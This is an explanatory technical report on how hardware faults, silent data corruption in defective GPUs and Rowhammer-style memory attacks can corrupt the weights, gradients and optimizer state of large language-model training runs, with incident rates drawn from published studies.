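# Hardware Faults, Memory Attacks and the Integrity of Machine Learning Training

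## Where a model's numbers live during training, and how they can be corrupted

A machine learning model is stored as a very large collection of numbers in computer memory. Training changes those numbers slightly at each of many thousands of steps, until the calculation they define gives useful answers. Large models train for weeks on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications at once. Training relies on the assumption that memory returns the bits a program stored in it and that processors compute correctly.

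Processors can compute wrong results, and values stored in memory can change. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied fifteen machines that a cloud provider had kept out of service because they computed wrong results without reporting any error. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA workstation card from an ordinary user program by reading other parts of that memory very fast. Whether the corruption is accidental or deliberate, the harm to a model depends on which number changed, by how much, and how long the wrong value stayed in place.

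### One training step

A training step begins when the software reads a batch of examples from storage into host memory (the CPU's main memory) and copies it to the GPU. The batch is used only for that step, so an error in the copy is discarded with it, but an error in the file on disk recurs every time the run reads the file.

In the forward pass, the GPU sends the batch through the model's layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The forward pass ends by computing the loss, a single number that measures how far the model's predictions were from the right answers. The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and uses the activations to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The activations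 are no longer needed after the backward pass, but the gradients are needed until the optimizer has used them to compute new weights.

Adam, one of the most popular optimizers, keeps two running averages for every weight. If *g* is the current gradient, it computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

and moves the weight by an amount roughly proportional to m/√v. The averages *m* (momentum) and *v* (variance) make up the optimizer state, and they carry errors forward. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the settings that Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, used as common practice, the share of a wrong gradient in *m* shrinks by a tenth at each step and falls below one percent of its first size after 44 steps. Its share in *v* takes about 693 steps to halve. A gradient that was wrong once, and that the GPU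 erased long ago, can therefore distort updates for hundreds of steps.

Many runs also hold each weight twice, as a 16-bit working copy for the forward and backward passes and a 32-bit master copy for the optimizer. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a paper on saving memory in training, gives the standard accounting. The working copy and the 16-bit gradient take 2 bytes each, and the master copy, momentum and variance take 4 bytes each, for a total of 16 bytes per weight. The language model GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, occupies 3 GB as a finished model and needs at least 24 GB to train, before counting activations. According to *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator* (2024), Meta's Llama 3 and the widely used library Megatron-LM add up gradients in 32 bits, which raises the total to 18 bytes per weight if no 16-bit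 gradient is also kept.

The software rewrites the working copy from the master copy after each update, so a flipped bit in the working copy lasts at most one step, though the bad gradients it caused still enter the optimizer state. A flipped bit in the master copy persists because later updates add small changes to the wrong number, and only further training can correct it.

Activations take the most memory. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives figures for training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 685 billion weights, on 256 GPUs. Without memory-saving measures, each GPU would need 199.5 GB: 131.0 GB for activations, 36.4 GB for weights and gradients, and 32.1 GB for the master copy and optimizer state. An H100, a common data-center GPU, has 80 GB. Engineers close the gap partly by storing numbers in fewer bits. The GPU can also discard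 activations and recompute them during the backward pass. Or it can move them to host memory, where they spend much of the step in a different kind of chip, and fetch them back when needed. If a transient fault corrupts an activation in the forward pass but not when the GPU recomputes it, the gradients are based on a different value from the one that produced the loss.

The training run periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and optimizer state from which it can restart. Any error in a checkpoint lasts as long as someone keeps that checkpoint. Errors can also persist in the finished model. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, point out that a deployed model's weights stay constant in memory while it answers requests. Nothing overwrites them, so a flipped bit in a weight remains until somebody reloads the model.

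### Many machines, one model

A large run would take too long on one GPU, so many GPUs share the work. The simplest way to divide it is data-parallel training, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients and all apply the same update, so the copies remain identical.

The averaging step is called all-reduce. *ZipCCL* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two operations in sequence. Each GPU adds up one slice of every GPU's gradients, and then all GPUs exchange the finished slices. With N workers, the result is (g₁ + … + g_N)/N. If one worker's gradient is off by *e*, the average is off by *e*/N, and every worker receives that wrong average. The workers' copies of the model still match afterwards, so comparing weights across machines would not reveal the error.

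Unlike a corrupted gradient, a flipped bit in one GPU's master copy of the weights makes that GPU persistently different from its peers, so comparing the copies can reveal the error. Many large runs, however, save memory by using fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU permanently stores only a slice of the weights, gradients and optimizer state and collects the other slices when it needs them. If the slices have no duplicates, a corrupted weight reaches every GPU at the next collection, and there is no clean copy to compare it with.

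### Faults, errors and integrity

All this threatens the integrity of training. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions of *integrity*. Many cover only unauthorized changes, which would exclude errors caused by a worn chip. A broader one covers "accidental or malicious alteration or destruction", and the glossary's *data integrity* entry extends the idea to data in storage, during processing and in transit. Applied to training, integrity means that the weights and optimizer state at every step match what the same program and data would have produced on working hardware.

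That standard is hard to apply because healthy GPUs can get different last digits when they add the same numbers in a different order. Ma and colleagues had to fix the order of instructions before they could attribute a difference to the hardware. Once they did, all their healthy machines gave exactly the same results.

Engineers mostly describe how integrity breaks using terms from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is the cause, such as a damaged multiplier circuit. An error is the resulting incorrect part of the system's state, such as a wrong product in an activation. A failure occurs when the error reaches the outside and the system delivers incorrect service. A fault doesn't always lead to a failure, since the damaged circuit may sit idle or the program may overwrite the wrong value before using it.

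Faults differ in how long they last. Altenbernd and colleagues list radiation as a source of transient faults, which come and go, and manufacturing defects and aging as sources of permanent or intermittent ones. An intermittent fault appears only under certain conditions, such as high temperature or heavy load, and a defective GPU often behaves this way. How long a fault lasts doesn't determine how long its errors last. A particle strike lasts an instant, but the bit it flips in a master weight can stay wrong for the rest of the run. Damage to a multiplier is permanent, but the errors it causes in activations disappear within the training step unless they reach the gradients.

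Errors also differ in whether they are detected. Memory with an error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits that let it repair some errors and report others. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the last few generations of its data-center GPUs correct single flipped bits and contain the errors they cannot correct, so that unaffected programs can continue. An error that the hardware detects but cannot repair, called a detected uncorrectable error (DUE), stops the affected work and causes delay. Silent data corruption (SDC) produces a wrong value without any signal, so the run continues with it. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, consider transient errors in arithmetic harder to detect than lasting failures in storage, because storage usually has error-correcting codes and a wrong result leaves no trace in the circuit that produced it. ECC on memory does not catch these arithmetic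 errors, because the result is already wrong when it is stored.

The last distinction is between accidental and deliberate faults. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of someone who heats a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause errors that let a program get around its security restrictions. Physically, this is a hardware fault. They also say that an outside fault usually needs a vulnerability, a weakness inside the system, to do harm, and they compare an intruder who exploits one to radiation that passes through a gap in the shielding. But an attacker can look for the few bits in a model that matter a great deal, while radiation strikes anywhere and will probably hit one that matters little.

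### What one flipped bit does to a number

How much a bit matters depends on the number format. Most large language models train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. Its value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.fraction

with the fraction read in binary. The weight 0.5 equals 2⁻¹ × 1.0, so its exponent field holds 126, or 01111110 in binary, and its fraction bits are all zero.

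| Bit that flips in 0.5 | Stored bits (sign, exponent, fraction) | New value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | 0.50390625 |
| Sign bit | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111111 0000000 | 1.0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0 00111110 0000000 | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

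Xia and colleagues number the exponent bits from 0 at the low end to 7 at the high end and give a general rule for flips. Flipping bit *j* multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2^j if the bit was 0, and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1, as long as the values before and after the flip are both finite. For the highest bit the factor is 2¹²⁸. Every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, including nearly all the weights of a typical network, has a 0 in that position. If the magnitude is between 1 and 2, flipping the highest bit produces infinity or NaN ("not a number", the format's marker for an undefined result). Gradients are often very small, and small numbers have more zeros in their exponent fields, so a random exponent flip is more likely to enlarge them than to shrink them. Averaging across a thousand workers does little to help, because it only reduces an error of 1.7 × 10³⁸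 to 1.7 × 10³⁵.

An experiment by Altenbernd and colleagues supports this. They trained a language model with 60 million weights for 1,000 steps and flipped one chosen bit position in the inputs to the GPU's matrix multiplications in about one step out of ten. Flips in the three highest exponent bits led to NaN. Flips in the next two raised the final loss beyond the normal variation between runs, while flips in the fraction bits or the sign bit made no noticeable difference. The model was small and the flips were far more frequent than real faults, so the result is better evidence of which bits are dangerous than of how often trouble occurs.

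Bfloat16's wide range is its main attraction, but it also makes the worst bit flips so damaging. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019) recommended the format because it converts easily to and from the 32-bit format FP32 and covers the same range, so engineers need not tune their settings to keep numbers in range. The older 16-bit format FP16 has only 5 exponent bits, so the same flip in 0.5 gives 32,768, which is still a serious error but 34 orders of magnitude smaller than in bfloat16. The master copy in FP32 is no safer than bfloat16, since it has the same 8 exponent bits.

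### DRAM and its three families

Nearly all of these numbers sit in DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. *ColumnKeeper* (Kakolyris, Bostancı and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The cells form a grid. To read even a single weight, the memory controller activates, or opens, an entire row, which connects all of that row's cells to the wires running down the columns. A strip of amplifiers, called the row buffer, senses the small change in voltage on each wire and holds the row's contents while the processor reads or writes. The controller has to close that row before it can open another in the same bank (a block of rows that share this circuitry). On the workstation card that Lin, Qu and Saileshwar attacked, a row holds 1 to 2 kilobytes, enough for 512 to 1,024 bfloat16 numbers.

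The charge leaks away, so the controller must refresh every row on a schedule by opening and closing it. The usual interval is 64 milliseconds in DDR4 memory and 32 in the newer DDR5. Refreshing restores faded charge but doesn't correct errors, so if a bit has already flipped, the next refresh restores the wrong value to full strength.

Programs depend on what Kakolyris and colleagues call memory isolation, which means that accessing one address does not change the data at any other. Rowhammer breaks this isolation by flipping bits in one row of memory through very many activations of the neighboring rows between refreshes.

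Three families of DRAM matter for machine learning. DDR and its low-power variant, LPDDR, serve as host memory. GDDR is the usual memory of gaming and workstation cards and of some server cards, such as NVIDIA's A6000. HBM, which stacks memory chips vertically, appears only in data-center accelerators such as the A100 and H100. The basic cell works the same way in all three. A large installation contains more than one family. For example, NVIDIA specifies 12 petabytes of HBM4 for a site with 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs, plus up to 30 petabytes of LPDDR5X attached to the CPUs. Any data that a training run moves to host memory there is stored in the LPDDR5X, which has its own error rates and protection.

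The numbers also pass through small, fast memories on the GPU chip on their way to the arithmetic units. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, which sets out when a faulty card qualifies for return, shows that some of these memories have an error-correcting code and others have only a parity bit, which can reveal a flipped bit but not correct it.

### Sharing a machine

An attacker needs to run a program on the same hardware to flip somebody else's bits from software. Cloud computing often makes that possible, because a provider may run several customers' virtual machines on one computer. Software keeps their addresses apart, but their data lie in the same physical memory chips, possibly in neighboring rows. Hong and colleagues studied this arrangement for models in ordinary host memory.

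Users can also share a GPU. Under time-slicing, they take turns on the processor while their data stay side by side in the GPU's memory. Some newer services divide a GPU among several users at once. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar assumed time-slicing, with the attacker's and the victim's data in the same memory bank and ECC switched off. Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers choose whether to switch ECC off. These conditions are realistic for small jobs and for models that serve requests on rented GPUs. A training run that occupies every GPU in its machines doesn't share them with other users, so defective hardware is a more likely source of corruption than an attack by another user.

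Attackers on shared hardware differ in how precisely they can target bit flips. Hong and colleagues distinguish a "surgical" attacker, who can flip a bit at an intended location in the victim's data, from a "blind" attacker, who can cause flips but can't control where they occur.

| Cause | Where the error begins | Does an attacker choose the location? |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation or another passing disturbance | Memory cells, registers or arithmetic units | No attacker |
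| Defective or aging processor | Mostly results of computation, repeatedly on the same chip | No attacker |
| Weak or worn DRAM cell | A fixed address in GPU or host memory | No attacker |
| Fault on an unprotected link | Gradients, weights or activations in transit | No attacker |
| Rowhammer, blind | DRAM that attacker and victim share | No |
| Rowhammer, surgical | DRAM that attacker and victim share | Yes, among the cells that can flip |

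## Processors that silently compute wrong results

A processor's arithmetic circuits are chains of transistors timed by a clock. At each tick, the next stage in the chain reads the voltages on its input wires as bits. If a transistor is faulty, or a signal arrives too late for the tick, the next stage reads a wrong bit. Most arithmetic circuits don't check their results, so the processor continues with the wrong number and the program gets no error message.

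### How the circuits go wrong

Some chips are flawed from the start. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021), a paper by engineers at Facebook (now Meta), explains that a factory can't etch billions of transistors equally well, so their electrical limits vary. The factory tests its chips, but *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), a study of defective processors at Google, reports that these tests are too short to be exhaustive because of their cost. A weak chip can pass them and start to fail within its first weeks or months of use, which engineers call an early-life failure.

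Chips that work correctly when new also wear out. Use gradually changes the electrical properties of transistors, which can slow a circuit. Designers leave a margin of voltage and speed so that a somewhat slower circuit still finishes in time, but errors begin once wear has used up that margin. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults in training, also lists aggressive voltage and frequency settings as a cause. A lower voltage or a faster clock leaves a smaller margin from the start.

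A circuit with very little timing margin fails only some of the time. Whether a signal arrives before the clock tick depends on power supply noise, clock frequency, temperature, and what the chip was doing just before. Vavelidou and colleagues call the resulting errors inconsistent, because the same instruction with the same inputs can give different outputs on the same chip.

Even a permanently stuck wire can cause intermittent errors, as a simulation of a small open-source processor showed. The simulation forced on the signal that tells a multiplication its first input is ready, then ran the same multiplication twice in a row. The first run started before the input had arrived from memory, so it multiplied a leftover zero and gave the wrong answer. The input had arrived by the time the second run started, so that answer was right.

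The team then tested more than 3,000 Google servers already under suspicion and found errors on 100 of them. Only one of the defective servers it analyzed failed a test that repeated a single instruction. The others failed only on longer sequences, sometimes a full program. A single defect could also affect several kinds of instruction, at rates that differed by up to six orders of magnitude. Factory tests are therefore very unlikely to catch such a chip.

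### Why error-correcting memory does not notice

ECC only checks that a value hasn't changed since memory stored it. If a faulty multiplier computes 2 × 3 as 5, the memory stores 5 with check bits computed from 5, so ECC later detects no error. Dixit and colleagues point out that many data paths inside a processor have no comparable protection.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study by NVIDIA and two universities, used a detailed simulation of a data-center GPU whose caches and main memory had error-correcting code (ECC). In each trial, the researchers fixed one point in the logic permanently at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small test programs, and compared the output with that of a fault-free run. About 25,000 trials ended in silent data corruption (SDC), and another 28,000 ended in a hang or in an error that the hardware reported. Nearly half of the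 faults that had any visible effect were therefore silent despite the ECC.

Only 1.01 percent of the wrong values were NaN or infinity, the results that training software most often checks for. About half were zeros, typically because a fault in the control circuits stopped a calculation from running. The simulated output memory initially held zeros, so a skipped calculation left a zero, but in a real training run it could leave old data instead. The remaining 48 percent were ordinary-looking numbers with some bits changed.

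These errors also differ from the single flipped bit that most experiments inject. Fewer than 40 percent of the bit-flip errors involved just one bit, and the exponent bits, where a flip does the most damage, changed least often. Faults in the control circuits often corrupted between 20 and 75 percent of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks. The simulation made every fault permanent, whereas many real defects are intermittent, so the results are better evidence of what the errors look like than of how often they happen.

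### The first reports, from ordinary processors

Large operators first described the problem in CPUs. Facebook's engineers traced missing files in a database to one core of one processor. The software computed each file's size before decompressing it, and that core computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it computed 1.1⁵² correctly. The software treated files with a computed size of 0 as empty and skipped them. Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) also reports less obvious errors, such as a result of 32,809 where the correct answer was 26,854. Dixit and colleagues found hundreds of such CPUs among hundreds of thousands of machines.

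*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines at Google. These cores had passed the manufacturer's tests and made mistakes only occasionally. Both companies' figures are close to the industry's current rough estimate of one defective device per thousand, as given by Vavelidou and colleagues.

### Twenty-three defective GPUs

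The most detailed account of the problem in GPUs comes from ByteDance. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 GPUs from the company's production clusters, all confirmed to compute wrong results. Ten had failed numerical checks when engineers ran real training workloads as an offline stress test. The other 13 had disrupted actual training jobs.

Some disruptions looked like programming errors. In one case, a division gave the wrong remainder, which produced an index beyond the end of a table, and the program crashed a few lines later in correct code. Engineers started by looking for a bug, and Zheng and colleagues report that such searches often took days or weeks.

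**When the faults appeared.** Burn-in, the period of heavy testing before a machine enters service, caught only 25 percent of cases. Another 25 percent appeared in the first two months of service and 10 percent within six months. The largest group, 40 percent, appeared around a year after deployment. (These shares cover all the company's confirmed cases. They don't give whole numbers out of 23, though they would for the 40 defective GPUs that the team's diagnosis system had found by the time it submitted the paper.)

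Zheng and colleagues conclude that the cause is cumulative wear rather than manufacturing defects. The vendor's analysis also suggested wear, because long periods of intensive computation gradually change the electrical resistance of the circuits. Error rates also typically rose once a GPU had started to fail, which fits wear better than a fixed flaw. But the dates show only when somebody first noticed an error. A GPU could have had a flaw since the factory that went unnoticed until a new model happened to require the instructions and numbers that triggered it. The late cases probably include both worn GPUs and GPUs with manufacturing defects.

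**Which calculations failed.** A GPU runs its work as a series of kernels, small programs that each perform one operation. Zheng and colleagues recorded the kernel in which each GPU's first error appeared. Converted from percentages to numbers of GPUs, their results are:

| Kernel where the first error appeared | GPUs out of 23 |
|---|---|
| General matrix multiplication | 4 |
| Mixture-of-experts layer (sends each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the model) | 4 |
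| FlashAttention (relates each word to the others) | 3 |
| RMSNorm (rescales activations) | 2 |
| Linear layer | 2 |
| Scatter (writes values to computed positions) | 2 |
| Several operations fused into one kernel | 2 |
| Mean | 2 |
| Internally implemented kernels | 2 |

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, but only four cases are listed as matrix multiplication. A test that only multiplies matrices would therefore miss the faults in many of these GPUs.

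The team used several number formats to test the four GPUs that had matrix-multiplication faults. NVIDIA's GPUs have CUDA cores, which do general-purpose arithmetic, and tensor cores, which are specialized for multiplying small blocks of matrices.

| GPU | Formats with wrong results | Formats with correct results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | FP32 | FP64, BF16, FP16, TF32, INT8 |
| 2 | FP32, FP64, TF32, INT8 | BF16, FP16 |
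| 3 | FP64 | FP32, BF16, FP16, TF32, INT8 |
| 4 | FP32, FP64, TF32, INT8 | BF16, FP16 |

All four GPUs multiplied correctly in bfloat16 and FP16, the 16-bit formats used for most of the computation in training, but each failed in FP32 or FP64, the 32- and 64-bit formats of the CUDA cores. Zheng and colleagues suggest that circuits for longer numbers are larger and so have more places where a fault can occur. That is plausible, but four GPUs are too few to establish it, and another ByteDance team found a GPU with the opposite pattern.

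Zheng and colleagues ran repeated matrix multiplications on three defective GPUs and found that the errors depended on the size of the input values. In FP32, two of the GPUs made errors at all the sizes tested, and the third made them only when its inputs fell within certain ranges. In FP64, one GPU got every result wrong and took 50 times as long as normal, while another was wrong less than 1 percent of the time. On one GPU the errors were smaller than 0.001, which later operations can easily absorb, and on another they reached the order of 10,000.

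Zheng and colleagues found no difference between defective and healthy GPUs in machine-check exceptions (the processor's own error reports), performance counters or status registers. The number of errors reported by ECC did not correlate with the corruption. Clock frequencies were normal, and so were temperatures relative to their limits. A data center that retires GPUs for running hot or reporting many memory errors would have kept the defective ones in service.

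The team states that memory was "not the source" of the corruption, and ECC protected both CPU and GPU memory in these cases. The lack of correlation with ECC error counts could not prove this by itself, because ECC doesn't count errors it fails to detect. The stronger evidence is that the same GPUs produced wrong results again when engineers repeated particular calculations, and that the errors depended on the kernel and the number format.

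### Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours

A study of GPUs that have already failed can't show how often failures happen. The best source for that is a second ByteDance paper, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). It reports on AEGIS, a system that checks selected calculations during training, which was deployed on the company's own language-model jobs. Over 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS confirmed 18 incidents of SDC on 13 GPUs. Only three showed up as a training failure, such as an unexpected NaN in the loss. The training software's own alarms would have missed the other 15.

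The rate follows directly:

35,000,000 GPU-hours ÷ 18 incidents ≈ 1.9 million GPU-hours per incident

10,000 GPUs × 24 hours = 240,000 GPU-hours per day

1.9 million ÷ 240,000 ≈ 8 days

A job on 10,000 GPUs would therefore average about one incident every eight days. This estimate is based on only 18 incidents, and if they were independent, its 95 percent confidence interval would be about five to fourteen days. Counting defective GPUs instead of incidents gives one per 2.7 million GPU-hours, or one every 11 days on a cluster of that size.

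The true rate was probably somewhat higher, because AEGIS checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications to save time and didn't cover some lighter operations. Lei and colleagues found one more defective GPU by other means. Every GPU had passed strict stress tests before entering the training cluster, so a company with weaker screening should expect more incidents.

Thirteen of the incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of defective GPUs as AEGIS found them. That suggests a limited number of defective GPUs, which fits poorly with the finding by Zheng and colleagues that 40 percent of cases appear after about a year of use. If wear keeps producing new defective GPUs, removing the old ones should help less. But the drop is weak evidence that the rate fell, because 18 independent incidents would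 split at least this unevenly about one time in ten even at a constant rate. The two papers also share several authors and draw on the same company's clusters, so some GPUs may appear in both.

Lei and colleagues examined eight machines that had shown silent data corruption. Three had faults in FlashAttention, three in matrix multiplication and one in RMSNorm. They traced one of the matrix-multiplication faults to a single execution unit, number 94. Its matrix hardware gave wrong bfloat16 results, while the general-purpose hardware in the same unit computed the same inputs correctly. The wrong numbers formed a regular pattern in the output, mostly in groups of four neighbors. Tung and colleagues saw similar regular spacing in their simulations, where one faulty circuit serves many parallel calculations.

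The eighth machine had a memory fault. A value stored in HBM during the forward pass had one bit changed when it was read in the backward pass, and ECC reported no error. Zheng and colleagues' statement that memory was not the source therefore holds for their cases but not for every case at ByteDance. Lei and colleagues observed no corruption from the links between GPUs, which they attribute to the links' several layers of error checking.

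### Comparing the reported frequencies

Other companies have published SDC frequencies, in very different units. Google gave one in *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, and another in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Meta has published an estimate for its data centers, and its paper on the language model Llama 3 gave the share of interruptions due to SDC. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted incidents handled by ByteRobust, the system that keeps ByteDance's training jobs running.

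| Source | Reported frequency | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 18 in 35 million GPU-hours | Confirmed incidents, most of them invisible to the training software |
| *Gemini* | One every week or two | Events expected to affect training, on an undisclosed number of Google's TPU chips |
| *Gemini 2.5* | About one training step in 6,700 | Steps that looked suspicious and proved corrupt when repeated |
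| Llama 3, as quoted by Tung and colleagues | 1.4% of unexpected interruptions | Stops that engineers traced to SDC |
| Meta | About one fault per thousand devices | A share of devices, with no period of time |
| Wan and colleagues | 6,096 "implicit" failures in three months | Mostly jobs that hung |

Google's "every week or two" is close to the eight days calculated from the AEGIS data, but the match may be a coincidence, because the rate per chip depends on how many chips Google used. The later figure is the product of the 0.25 percent of training steps that Google repeated on suspicion and the 6 percent of those repeats that revealed real hardware corruption. Converting it to days requires the length of a step. Assuming ten seconds per step, one step would be corrupted every 18 or 19 hours. That is far more often than the AEGIS rate, but one defective chip can corrupt several steps before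 engineers remove it, and the run used several groups of 8,960 chips.

Wan and colleagues report that the Llama 3 run used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and was interrupted every 2.78 hours on average, or roughly 470 times. The 1.4 percent attributed to SDC is about six interruptions, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Because Meta's figure covers only SDC that interrupted the run, it is more fairly compared with the three AEGIS incidents that caused visible failures, one per 12 million GPU-hours, than with the overall AEGIS rate, which appears higher than Meta's. On that basis Meta saw SDC about three times as often as ByteDance, but with only six events against three, chance could explain much of the gap.

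Meta's figure of one fault per thousand devices has no stated time period, so it can't be compared directly with a rate. ByteDance's 13 defective GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or about 4,000 GPU-years, amount to roughly three per thousand GPUs per year. The two figures are at least of the same order of magnitude.

ByteRobust's 6,096 implicit errors are not a count of SDC, although Zheng and colleagues cite them next to Google's and Meta's SDC figures. They consist of 5,506 hung jobs, 442 slowdowns and 148 cases of NaN, across 778,135 training jobs. A job can hang because of a network fault or a configuration mistake. Bad data and software bugs can also produce NaN, and most SDC produces none. ByteRobust's data on 19 large jobs give a better indication of how rare SDC is among failures. Only 1.23 percent of failures in those jobs reached the replay test that Wan and colleagues reserve for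 suspected SDC and other unexplained faults.

### How reproducible the faults are

Both 2026 ByteDance studies found that the same GPUs fail repeatedly. In the AEGIS deployment, every detected incident came from a lasting fault that engineers could reproduce on the same device, not from a one-time event such as a particle strike. The time until the next error ranged from seconds to days. One GPU passed all its offline tests after a reboot, then corrupted data again a month later with the same memory fault.

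The studies differ on whether a defective GPU fails every time. Zheng and colleagues reran the workload that had raised the alarm and measured the share of replays that produced a wrong result. It ranged from 100 percent on some GPUs to 0.000001 percent on others, or one replay in 100 million. A rate that low is measurable only on a very short calculation, because even at one millisecond each, 100 million replays take 28 hours. Lei and colleagues report that none of their faults appeared on every run. The difference probably comes from how each team found its GPUs. The stress tests that preceded the AEGIS deployment would easily have caught a GPU that always fails, while Zheng and colleagues included GPUs caught by offline testing.

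When Zheng and colleagues added extensive monitoring code to two defective GPUs, their error rates fell, apparently because the extra work altered the timing of the calculations.

Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on a defective GPU, and one run diverged from the rest. They traced the error to a matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times. The correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. They estimate an overall error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹.

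That figure can't be a rate per replay. Three different wrong outcomes in 920,000 replays give a rate of at least 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per replay, more than 1,600 times higher. The true rate is higher if any of those outcomes occurred more than once. The figure might instead be a rate per number computed, since one matrix multiplication produces many numbers. If there were exactly three errors, it would fit a multiplication that produces about 1,600 numbers. Lei and colleagues don't state the denominator, so their figure can't be compared with the one in 100 million that Zheng and colleagues measured per replay. For the same GPU, the chance of a visible error was one in 50 per training run and at least a few in a million per matrix multiplication.

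## How one wrong value spreads through a training run

When a defective GPU computes a wrong number, the next operation uses it as if it were correct. Some later operations shrink or overwrite the error, while others spread it to thousands of other values. Most language models are transformers, whose layers have two main parts. Attention lets each token (a word or piece of a word) take in information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both parts consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so a wrong number can first appear in one of these.

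### From one product to a whole row

In a layer's multiplication Y = XW, X has one row of activations per token and W holds the weights. Each entry of Y is a sum of products, so if a faulty circuit gets one product wrong, one entry of Y is wrong. The next multiplication uses that entry in every sum along its row, so all of that token's activations are slightly or badly wrong. Attention can then carry the error to later tokens in the same text.

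Ma and colleagues measured how often real hardware produces such errors. They paired each of their 15 faulty machines with a healthy one and trained the same model on both with the same data. In the first of three experiments, they compared the outputs of every attention and feed-forward block in the forward and backward passes, then overwrote the faulty machine's outputs with the healthy machine's so that each block started from correct inputs.

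Three of the 15 machines made no errors in this test. On the worst machine, 2.9 percent of the attention outputs in the forward pass were wrong. On another, errors appeared only in the backward pass of the feed-forward network and affected fewer than one number in 100 trillion. The errors came in bursts, separated by long stretches in which every number matched.

The size of the errors varied just as widely. At its peak, the average relative error among the wrong numbers was under 2 percent on one machine and about 10¹³ on another. A ratio that large probably means the correct value was almost zero, because the same machine's gradients were off by at most 1.7 percent overall in the second experiment.

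The test probably made the machines look more reliable than they were. Constantly comparing results slowed the processors, and less busy processors made fewer errors. One machine rarely erred in this test but produced wrong gradients at every step when the researchers compared results only once per step.

### Softmax, normalization and the residual path

Attention computes three sets of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies queries by keys to get scores, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The output is the average of the tokens' values, weighted by those shares. A wrong score can do only limited damage at this point because its share can't exceed 1, however large the score is. The output is still an average of ordinary values, though weighted toward the wrong tokens. Softmax doesn't limit the values themselves,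 so a very large error in one can push the output far outside its normal range.

Normalization also limits the size of errors. RMSNorm, the common version, divides a token's activations by their root mean square. If one of a token's 4,096 activations becomes enormous, the division reduces it to a magnitude of about 64, the square root of 4,096, and pushes all the others close to zero. This bounds the error but removes the rest of the token's information from that block's input.

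Residual connections add each block's input to its output. They carry correct values past a block that computed a wrong one, which helps dilute a small error, but they also carry a large error straight to the following layers.

Xia and colleagues tested where in this chain errors do the most harm. They trained two small language models, with 124 and 135 million weights, and at 1 percent of training steps flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers in a chosen output. Faults in the values and in the feed-forward network caused large jumps in the loss, which later training mostly removed. Faults in the queries and keys caused only modest jumps but left the largest differences at the end of training. Softmax had suppressed most of the numerical error, but the model had still learned while attending to the wrong words.

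A normal-looking loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a forward-pass error was harmless. Altenbernd and colleagues pushed attention scores as high as 3 × 10²⁰ with little effect on the final loss. But their fault-free runs, which started from different random weights, varied by 0.006 in final loss, which could hide a small effect. Xia and colleagues could detect much smaller lasting effects because their repeated fault-free runs differed by less than 0.0005.

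### Into the gradients

In the backward pass, each layer receives G, the gradient of the loss with respect to its output Y, and performs two multiplications:

weight gradient = XᵀG

input gradient = GWᵀ

The optimizer uses the weight gradient to update W. The input gradient goes to the previous layer, which repeats the procedure. One wrong entry in G corrupts an entire column of the weight gradient and an entire row of the input gradient. The error then reaches every earlier layer through the input gradient. An error in computing the weight gradient itself stays in that matrix.

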